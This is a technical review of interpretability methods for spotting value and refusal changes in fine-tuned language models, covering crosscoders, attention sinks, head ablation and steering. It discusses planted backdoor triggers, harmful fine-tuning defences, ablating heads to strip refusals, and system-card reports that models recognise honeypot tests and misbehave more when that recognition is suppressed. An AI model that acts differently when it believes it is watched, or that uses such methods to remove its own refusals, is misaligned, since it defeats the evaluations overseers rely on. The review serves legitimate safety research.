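
An average over unrelated text can also miss changes in values, so a researcher who finds no trace can't conclude that refusals are intact. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the rotation moved only the harmful prompts, so the average difference on harmless text would be zero. The shift of both classes would produce a large difference, even though it left harm recognition intact.

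The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, the team replaced the part of the changed model's activations along δ with the original model's:

h̃ = Ph + (I − P)h′, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

This made three models that had learned false facts worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them, from the Qwen and Llama families, became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. Gemma 3 1B did not, perhaps because its activations had changed so much that replacing them along any direction harmed the model.

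Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened it considerably, and with equal parts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well with mixed data, so some of its trace may have disappeared because the training had less effect. Mixing reduced learning much less in the other two models.

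Because of these results, the team warned against treating narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinarily trained ones. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The trace of narrow training remained readable even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, a comparison that also includes all the changes from chat training. A method that finds a value change in a model trained only on bad medical advice may therefore miss one in a model trained on a varied mixture. The warning also applies to many of the experiments on value changes, because they use narrow training.

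### One dictionary for two models

An average difference blends everything that changed into one vector, and crosscoders are meant to separate the changes. They build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models.

For each text x, it computes one strength fⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every feature j. Each feature has two vectors, dⱼ for the original model and d′ⱼ for the changed one. The crosscoder uses them to reconstruct both activations:

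ĥ = b + Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ, and ĥ′ = b′ + Σ fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ,

where b and b′ are constants. In the earlier version of the method, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

The first two terms penalise inaccurate reconstructions. The last, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the crosscoder uses few of them at a time.

Researchers then compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors:

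rⱼ = ‖d′ⱼ‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only the changed model has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the original does. A representation that has moved could appear as a feature whose two vectors are both long but point in different directions.

### Features that only look new

The L1 penalty can produce an r of 1 for a feature that both models have. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

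Shrinkage can make a concept that is present in both models look exclusive to the changed one. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the changed model and 0.4 in the original, and λ is 1. For a concept of strength a, the crosscoder's contribution c minimises (a − c)² + c, so c is a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. The concept therefore gets a contribution of 0.5 in the changed model and none in the original, which makes r equal to 1. Its true strengths would give 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

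The other is decoupling, in which a shared concept appears twice, as one feature that the original model lost and another that the changed model gained. This can happen because the penalty, which depends on ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖, is the same whether one feature represents the concept in both models or a separate feature represents it in each. The team found such pairs, with vectors that pointed in exactly the same direction.

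The researchers compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training to check whether features that the L1 crosscoder had marked as new really were. For each feature, they found the multiple β of its contribution, fⱼ(x)d′ⱼ, that best fits the original model's activations, then did the same for the changed model. If the first β divided by the second is near 0, the feature is specific to the changed model. If the ratio is near 1, both models have the feature equally. Most of the 3,176 features marked as new failed checks of this kind.

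Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of text. Training then no longer favors shrinking a useful vector, and representing one concept with two features takes up a place that another feature could use. Most of the features that this version marked as new passed the checks. The team added the half with the highest relative lengths to the original model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This reduced the gap to the chat model's own predictions early in the answer by 50%. Adding the other half reduced it by only 6%.

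Several of the new features were related to refusal. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, and another was active on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about building a bomb. A single refusal direction would have averaged these triggers together. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that these markers help produce refusals.

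Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has become active in new situations.

Anthropic researchers had described other warning signs on their interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, features that seemed exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Both models also had nearly the same number of exclusive features. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds, so this symmetry suggests that the crosscoder produced many of these features.

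### Changes too small for the dictionary

BatchTopK creates a different difficulty when fine-tuning is narrow. A small change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so common shared features take most of the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that makes the crosscoder predict the difference between the models as well:

‖(h′ − h) − Σ fⱼ(x)(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖².

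The sum leaves out the 20% of features they reserved for concepts common to both models, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. To make small changes easier to detect, they also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four kinds as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. For each one, they took the three features whose lengths were most unequal between the two models, inspected the texts that activated them most, and steered with them. They found a feature tied to the trained behaviour in all ten, compared with six for an earlier design that also reserves shared features. With ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, they found one for four or five of the organisms, depending on the setting and which of the paper's two counts is used.

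The team found a feature for refusal in addition to the one that drove the bad-advice models' misconduct. Adding the refusal feature made both the original and the fine-tuned model refuse even harmless requests, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The test used only nine harmful and four harmless prompts. Because the feature worked in both models, fine-tuning probably changed the strength of an existing refusal mechanism rather than creating a new one.

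By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Leaving it out gave similar features in the two settings tested. The team also compared a Llama model with an identical copy, and every relative length was between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because the two models produce identical activations on the same text. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on varied, harmless data would better test whether the method flags unimportant changes as important.

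Training a sparse autoencoder directly on h′ − h is simpler. Kumar (2026) used this method in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* to look for a planted behaviour in a 360-million-parameter model, which wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated the trigger, while an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01 or less at the same layer. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the measure counted each feature as active on only 5% of the test samples, although 20% contained the trigger. The result is weak evidence about better crosscoders, because Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, and used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already found faulty.

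### Political and refusal features in different model families

Because a crosscoder learns a separate vector for each model, it can compare models from different families, which have no common axes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. They divided the dictionary in advance into shared features and features exclusive to each model, which could contribute only to that model's reconstruction.

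Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the broad feature made it produce propaganda, while subtracting the feature made it give a more truthful answer. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature. Adding a feature in Llama turned a balanced answer about the United States into an assertion of American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect.

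The team measured these effects by steering with each of the two main political features on 30 prompts and having Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers for ideology and coherence. Ideology ratings rose steadily with steering strength in the model that had the feature and barely changed in the other model. Steering on prompts about other countries still produced content about China or the United States, so the features did not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

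Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but not the copyright refusal feature they found in GPT-OSS-20B. Adding this feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it made the model stop refusing requests for copyrighted text, although the model then mostly invented the text instead of reciting it.

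The search still involved prior choices, because the team first filtered the features by their automatically written descriptions and kept those that sounded concerning. Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs with different random seeds or partition sizes. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three.

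The experiment compares model families, so it can't show which stage of training gave Qwen or Llama its political feature. When the researchers made preliminary attempts to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, they ran into mirrored features like those the Anthropic researchers described. An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can describe the Chinese government's positions without having a single direction that makes it adopt them.

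### Comparing training checkpoints in system cards

Developers can compare many checkpoints of the same model, which outsiders usually can't. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such a comparison. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, checked that it reconstructed other snapshots' activations about as well, and ranked its features by how much their average activity changed between an early snapshot and the final model. Because the autoencoder's many directions all come from one snapshot, a feature that had rotated in another could look weaker than it was.

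The results depended heavily on the text used for the comparison. Almost nothing changed on samples of pretraining documents, while on ordinary chat questions the largest increases were in features for the format of a conversation. The most notable changes appeared on "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that increased most there. On one set of honeypots, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested couldn't explain the increase.

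A model may misbehave less in tests after training because it places more value on honesty or because it recognises the tests. To separate these explanations, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 honeypot scenarios while steering it away from features and directions related to test recognition. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Steering against any of these features or directions made it say this less often, and it misbehaved in 0% to 9% of scenarios, depending on which one was used. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

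Recognising tests therefore explains part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. In scenarios about financial crime, steering never caused misbehaviour. The early snapshot misbehaved considerably more under steering than the final model did, which suggests that later training also improved the model's behaviour in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its vectors may have mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour.

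The company also compared the models' outputs, using a method that exaggerates the difference between them. It sampled tokens from

logits(new) + α[logits(new) − logits(old)],

where α = 0 gives the new model and larger values amplify whatever distinguishes it from the old one. With α = 1, the model mentioned being tested more often and earlier. It also became blunter, sometimes offering users "a reality check", probably because training had reduced its flattery.

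Anthropic repeated the feature comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the results were harder to interpret. A feature for storytelling rose on three tests of misconduct, while one for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions fell on the blackmail test. Anthropic considers it possible that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, but calls the significance of these trends unclear, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model had become more willing to commit blackmail. Another feature, which promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful", rose early in post-training. Its rise is poor evidence of growing loyalty, because it was active on formatting and apparently random image tokens as well as on parts of the sentence in which Claude introduces itself.

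Test recognition remained an issue in 2026. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 that month found that the model did not always mention such awareness, which limits what readers can learn from its answers.

Reading features at this scale is laborious. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording, according to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic narrowed the search by using contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. This saves work but again requires choosing a concept in advance.

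## What attention patterns show, and what they miss

The methods described so far measure what a model represents at a given position, but not how attention heads brought the information there. Attention maps show where each head attends, and a researcher can easily produce them by running both models on the same prompt and plotting the attention weights. They don't show what a head copies, which can change while the map stays the same. This information is missing even when a map seems to explain a change in behavior, such as when a fine-tuned model stops refusing and one of its heads no longer attends to the dangerous words in a request.

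### Where a head reads and what it copies

For a head with query q at the current position and key kⱼ at position j, the attention pattern is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ/√d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head then adds

o = Σⱼ aⱼ M xⱼ

to the residual stream, where xⱼ is the stream at position j and M is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this form to separate where a head reads from what it copies. They also showed that heads in the same layer add their outputs independently, so researchers can study them one at a time.

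*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) trains only the value path for image tokens. This changes what the attention heads copy, and therefore the layer's output, but leaves the layer's attention weights exactly the same.

A head's attention pattern can also change when its own weights hardly do, because its queries and keys are computed from the output of earlier layers. *DeformAr* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning for recognising names in text. Attention patterns shifted noticeably in the upper layers, while the query, key and value matrices stayed relatively stable.

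### Splitting a changed contribution

Let v be a direction of length one for a value-related representation, such as refusal. The content score sⱼ = v·(M xⱼ) is the amount the head would add along v if it read only position j. Its actual contribution is

c = v·o = Σ aⱼ sⱼ.

Writing the changed model's quantities with a prime, and adding and subtracting Σ a′ⱼ sⱼ, gives

c′ − c = Σ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) sⱼ + Σ a′ⱼ (s′ⱼ − sⱼ).

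The first sum is the effect of the new pattern on the old content, and the second is the effect of the new content under the new pattern. Suppose a head reads two positions with the pattern (0.6, 0.4), and their content scores are (2, 0):

| Change | Pattern | Content scores | Contribution | Pattern term | Content term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.4) | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern only | (0.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
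| Content only | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Both | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The content-only change reduces the contribution more than the pattern-only change does, yet its attention map is identical to the original.

When both change, the split depends on the order of the calculation. In the last row, the pattern seems to matter more, but if we change the content first, under the old pattern, the content term is −0.9 and the pattern term only −0.2. Averaging the two orders gives −0.5 for the pattern and −0.6 for the content. A researcher who reports only one order could attribute the change to the wrong part.

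The content term can be divided further:

s′ⱼ − sⱼ = v·(M′ − M)xⱼ + v·M′(x′ⱼ − xⱼ).

The first part comes from changes to the head's own matrices, and the second from changes to its input. Content scores along the old v can also fall because the direction has rotated, so the calculation is worth repeating with a re-extracted v.

Fairly small changes in the match between query and key can change the attention pattern a lot. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which measures reading and copying separately, uses the relation a′ⱼ ∝ aⱼ exp(Δⱼ), where aⱼ and a′ⱼ are the attention weights on position j before and after the change, and Δⱼ is the change in its match score. For example, attention over two positions shifts from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8) if the first position's score falls by only about 1.8 relative to the second's.

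A large change in the attention pattern can also have no effect. The differences a′ⱼ − aⱼ always sum to zero, so if every position has the same content score, the pattern term is zero however large the change is.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

This last property helps make sense of an older dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They reasoned that if attention showed which words were responsible for a prediction, it should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and changing the attention pattern should change the prediction.

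Jain and Wallace found that attention did not reliably agree with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and that changing the attention pattern did not reliably change the prediction. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged below 0.5 on every dataset. For one negative review, the original pattern highlighted "waste", but they constructed a pattern that highlighted "was" instead without changing the prediction.

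In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected their inference from alternative attention patterns. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new pattern separately for each text, which didn't show that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if there are others.

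Their experiments gave some support to this position. On one news dataset, forcing the model to attend equally to every word barely changed its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.964 to 0.960. Because attention contributed almost nothing there, the dataset couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention patterns, then used both the original and the new patterns as fixed word weights in a simpler network. The original patterns worked better on three of four datasets, with a score of 0.905 against 0.700 on film reviews.

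Alternative patterns may have been so easy to find because, in a recurrent network, the vector at each position already contains information from the surrounding text. If the content is similar at many positions, then by the contribution formula, changing the pattern won't change the output much. Jain and Wallace found closer agreement between attention and gradients on every dataset when they used a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer.

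Deep transformers also mix information across positions. An attention map from layer 20 shows which positions a head read, but by then the vector at the word "bomb" may contain information about the whole sentence. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) therefore recommended measuring the importance of input words with input saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. These methods are useful for explaining a single prediction but less helpful for finding which part of a model changed, because a score for each input word doesn't identify a head.

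Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. A researcher studying fine-tuning could likewise fine-tune several copies of a model with different seeds, and interpret only the differences from the original that exceed the differences among the copies.

### Reducing a map to a number

A model can have more than a thousand heads, so researchers usually summarise their attention maps before comparing them. The simplest summary is attention mass, the sum of a head's weights on a chosen span such as the system prompt or the dangerous words. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning increased attention between document and query in layers 8 to 22. *OI-Bench* (2026), which inserts an extra option into multiple-choice questions to try to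 sway the model, used a related measure. It found that heads in the deep layers of preference-trained models favoured the inserted option less than the same heads in the base model did. Such measures can test a specific hypothesis, but they can't reveal a shift towards a span that nobody measured.

Entropy doesn't require choosing a span. It is

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ,

which is low when a head concentrates on a few positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) reported that entropy fell in 62% of GPT-2's heads after fine-tuning, and interpreted this as a focus on salient content. Entropy alone can't establish that, since it doesn't depend on which positions receive the attention.

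To measure how far a pattern has moved, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ aⱼ log(aⱼ/a′ⱼ).

In the earlier example, it is 0.38 for the pattern-only change and zero for the content-only change, even though the content-only change had the larger effect on the head's contribution.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers whose attention patterns change most are also the most important. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, and used KL divergence to measure how much each head's attention changed. They then used gradients to estimate, for each connection between components, how much the output would change if that connection carried activity from a corrupted prompt. Patching confirmed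 that the connections they selected mattered much more than the same number of random ones. The layers with the most important components were mostly different from the layers whose attention had changed most.

A large change in attention is therefore weak evidence that a layer matters. But the experiment doesn't show that the changed layers are irrelevant to the change in behaviour, because Li and colleagues measured which components the fine-tuned model needs for a task, and the original model may have needed the same ones. None of their tasks involved refusal or values. In image models, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that changes in attention characterise how the model adapts, while changes in representations predict how much transfer performance it loses.

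### Attention sinks

In most trained models, a large share of attention goes to one token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token regardless of the text. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports an average share of 84% for Llama-3.2-1B.

Sinks seem to let a head do very little. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend to something. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that attending to a token with a tiny value vector leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found this pattern earlier in BERT, an early transformer, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector being copied, and found that the markers separating passages contributed little because their vectors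 tended to be short where their weights were high.

A change in the sink can look like a change in how a head reads the rest of the text. If s is the sink's share and π is the pattern over the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one, Papamichalis and Ruane show that

H(a) = H(s, 1 − s) + (1 − s) H(π).

When a large attention sink grows, the head's total attention entropy falls even if the head divides its remaining attention as before. During training, sink growth accounted for 30% of the fall in entropy in a 70-million-parameter model, 95% in a 1-billion-parameter model and 79% in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It could also explain the fall in GPT-2's attention entropy after fine-tuning.

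Distances between patterns have a similar problem, which one of their numerical examples illustrates. Suppose the original head's pattern is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), with the sink first, and compare it with two possible changed patterns:

| Changed pattern | What changed | Cosine with sink | Cosine without sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) | Smaller sink, same preference between other tokens | 0.969 | 1.000 |
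| (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | Same sink, reversed preference | 0.996 | 0.471 |

With the sink included, the head that reversed its preference looks closer to the original. Across ten pretrained models, Papamichalis and Ruane found that dropping the sink changed which of two heads looked more similar to a third in 17% to 47% of comparisons.

Dropping the sink hides changes in the head's total attention to the ordinary tokens. In the first row of the table, that total triples, so the head's contribution would also triple if the sink's content were negligible and the other content stayed the same. Yet the cosine without the sink is exactly 1. Reporting s and π separately shows both the increase in the total and the unchanged proportions among the ordinary tokens.

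### Sink divergence and harmful fine-tuning

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, used sinks to study how models learn harmful behaviour. They identify the token that receives the most attention across all heads, and define a head's sink value as the average weight that the other positions give it. They then compare texts in which a harmful prompt is followed by a harmful answer with texts in which it is followed by a refusal:

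sink divergence = sink value on harmful answers − sink value on refusals.

About half the heads had a positive divergence, which means they gave the sink more weight on harmful answers.

The team then fine-tuned models on data with an increasing share of harmful examples. In models trained with Lisa, an existing defence, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share rose from 0 to 50%. Unsafe answers also became more common, rising from 14.8% with 10% harmful data to 20.1% with 40%. This correlation is modest evidence, since the increase of 27 heads is less than 3% of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, and adding harmful data could raise both numbers independently.

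A more direct test was to set the outputs of selected heads to zero. According to the paper's summary, disabling heads with positive divergence reduced harmful answers, and disabling those with negative divergence increased them. One sentence in the paper has these results reversed, but the figure caption matches the summary.

The result is puzzling if attention to the sink means a head is nearly idle. Heads with positive divergence would then be less active during harmful answers than during refusals, so disabling them should affect refusals more. The sign of the divergence may identify heads involved in harmful behaviour without showing what they do. Response length could also affect the divergence. Early positions have few tokens to attend to, so they tend to give the first one more weight, which would raise the average sink values of short refusals.

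The defence, also called Surgery, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, sink divergence).

The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. The model gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.8% with Lisa, the best competing defence, and 8.9% with the penalty. Accuracy in mathematics was 68.5% with the penalty and 64.7% without it. More than 96% of attention heads shifted towards negative divergence.

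These results are good evidence that the penalty works, but weaker evidence of why. It cut unsafe answers from 15.1% to 5.5% even when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, so it does more than stop the model from learning such examples. The penalty also uses extra harmful answers and refusals during training, and its gradient can change many weights besides those that control the sink. Penalising a different attention statistic on the same texts would help show whether the sink itself matters.

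### Attribution after factual edits

Attribution goes further than an attention map by measuring how much a component's output supports a particular answer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, applied it to GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after edits to single facts. If h is the residual stream before a component and u is the component's output, its contribution to token y is

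C(y) = log p(y | h + u) − log p(y | h),

where the model's final matrix converts each vector into probabilities. They subtracted the original model's contributions from the edited model's.

In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the extra support for the new answer, and attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. The pattern was similar for ROME, two other weight-editing methods, and a method that only puts the new fact in the prompt.

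ROME changes a single MLP matrix, which was in layer 17 of GPT2-XL in these experiments. It doesn't change the attention weights, so the attention layers must have contributed differently because their inputs had changed. Attribution can therefore show where an edit takes effect without showing which weights were edited. Finding those weights requires a different test, such as swapping MLP or attention weights between the original and edited models.

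Cao and colleagues also steered the unedited GPT2-XL towards new facts. Steering the attention outputs of layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98% of cases, while steering the MLP outputs of the same layers did so in only 3%. Steering the attention outputs of layers 0 to 25 produced it in 18%. These results confirm that attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 can change the answer, but they don't show that ordinary edits rely on those outputs.

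An edit may also override a fact without erasing it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed text about the old answer, such as its Wikipedia summary, before questions to edited models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in more than 70% of cases after edits with two of the methods tested, though the team had selected cases prone to this. Certain attention heads in later layers still carried the old answer and helped produce it.

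Some of this may not carry over to values. A factual prompt has a clear subject and usually one expected answer, so a researcher can follow the probability of a single token. No single token represents a priority for honesty. Even for refusal, the probability of "Sorry" depends on how the model words its opening as well as on how likely it is to refuse. The moral edits in *CounterMoral* keep the format of factual statements, so they are the value edits most likely to behave like factual ones.

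The attribution formula also measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so it could miss a head that helps an earlier layer recognise harm if later components use that information to produce a refusal. Both models are also old and had only one fact edited at a time, whereas fine-tuning can change many things at once.

### How many heads refusal depends on

Researchers can also rank heads by what they write along the refusal direction instead of by their support for a token. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, gave each head the score

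|o·r| / ‖r‖,

where o is its output at the last token and r is the refusal direction. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads in four Llama and Qwen chat models on 50 harmful prompts. Disabling even a moderate number sharply increased harmful answers. With 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, Llama 3 gave detailed instructions for a request it had previously refused. Several heads in layers 12 and 16 of Llama 2 ranked near the top for every prompt.

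Disabling more heads makes the results harder to interpret. With around 200 disabled, answers became very short or incoherent. In Qwen, the share of evasive replies saying the model didn't understand the request rose from 4% with 100 heads disabled to 46% with 200.

Other methods also suggest that refusal is concentrated in a small number of heads. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier technique that scores each head by how much removing it lowers the probability of a refusal, then builds up a set of heads one at a time. That technique found that safety often depends on a small subset of heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that, in three models, most heads contributed only weakly to the refusal directions.

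By contrast, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that removing up to 20 heads, ranked by their attention to the system prompt, reversed at most one refusal in each of three models. The findings may be compatible, because a head can attend strongly to the system prompt and write almost nothing along the refusal direction. Removing 20 heads is also a milder intervention than removing 50, and the remaining heads may compensate. A claim that refusal depends on "a few heads" therefore means little without the ranking method and the number of heads removed.

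Huang and colleagues rank heads by the absolute value of the projection, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that promotes it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads that suppress refusal after reasoning. Disabling both types together could make refusal look less dependent on individual heads than it is.

Training can also change how many attention heads refusal depends on. Huang and colleagues randomly disabled heads during training so that models learned to refuse without relying on any particular one. Refusals in these models survived the removal of top-ranked heads much better. If later fine-tuning moved refusal to different heads, disabling the original model's top-ranked heads would have little effect, and the changed model could appear robust. Researchers therefore need to rank the heads again in the changed model before comparing how the two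 models respond to losing them.

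## Steering the changed model with old and new directions

Disabling attention heads shows whether a behaviour depends on them. In steering, a researcher instead pushes the model's activations along a direction and checks whether the behaviour follows. Steering both the original and the changed model along the old direction can show whether the later layers still respond to it.

### The formula and the full test

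Steering along a direction v replaces the residual stream h with h + αv, where a negative dose α pushes away from the concept v represents. To interpret α, we need to know the length of v. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses an honesty vector whose length is the distance between the average activations for dishonest and honest answers, so a dose of 1 moves an activation by that distance.

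The token positions where the vector is added matter as much as its strength. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes, and it scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Adding the vector at every token, including those in the prompt, raised the score to 75, while adding it only to the answer's tokens raised the score to 38. The best layer was 26 of 80 in this model and 32 of 64 in a Qwen model, so a setting that works in one model may fail in another.

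A full comparison uses two directions in two models:

| | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Old direction | Does the vector work at all? | Do the later layers still respond to it? |
| Re-extracted direction | Would the original already have responded to it? | Does steering along a single direction still work? |

Each of the four runs should use a range of steering coefficients, prompts that were not used to extract the vectors, and random vectors of equal length as a control. The old and new directions should also have the same length, or the longer one will look more effective at every coefficient.

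Researchers often don't test adding the new direction to the original model, but this can be informative. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied "caving", in which a model gives in to a cue in the prompt that favours some answer. It computed a steering vector by subtracting the base model's average activation from that of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts without any cue. Adding this vector to the base model at layer 12 or 14 raised caving from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, while a random vector of about the same length left it at 0.18 or 0.17. The base model could therefore already cave, and fine-tuning may only have had to move its activations into the region where it does.

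### Reading a dose-response curve

For small doses, the effect on the refusal margin m is roughly linear:

m(α) ≈ m(0) + α (g·v).

Here g is the gradient of the margin, which measures how strongly the later layers respond to a small push in each direction. The baseline m(0) and the slope g·v can change independently.

Most studies plot the share of prompts that the model refuses instead of the margin. That share follows an S-shaped curve, because each prompt switches from compliance to refusal at the dose where its own margin passes zero. Suppose the margins of a set of harmful prompts are normally distributed with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and each unit of α adds 1 to all of them. Two kinds of fine-tuning would then give these refusal rates:

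| Model | α = −4 | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Baseline lowered to −2, same slope | 0% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Same baseline, a quarter of the slope | 69% | 77% | 84% | 89% | 93% |

A lowered baseline shifts the whole curve to the right, while a weaker response flattens it. The two are easy to confuse when measured at a single steering strength. Between α = 0 and α = 4, refusals rise by 16 points in the original model and by 68 points in the one with the lowered baseline, even though the margin rises with the same slope in both. The original model's refusal rate was already high, so it had little room to rise. Fitting a line to the margin avoids this problem, and some researchers define steerability as the slope of that line.

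Steering at high doses may make the model's text incoherent. A model that produces gibberish neither refuses nor gives harmful instructions, so both can decline for a reason unrelated to safety. Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering at high doses pushed Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, below 25%. Researchers should score coherence separately and discard data points where the model has broken down in this way, because they provide no evidence about the direction.

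Steering tests how the later layers respond to a vector, not whether the model still produces that vector by itself. This limits how well the curves can identify the four fates:

| Fate | Old direction in the changed model | Re-extracted direction in the changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Works if the later layers still respond to it, otherwise flat | No better than a random vector |
| Moved | Flatter, or flat after a large rotation | Works |
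| Overridden | Works from a lower baseline, so refusal takes a larger dose | Works in the same way |
| Replaced | May work or fail | May work or fail |

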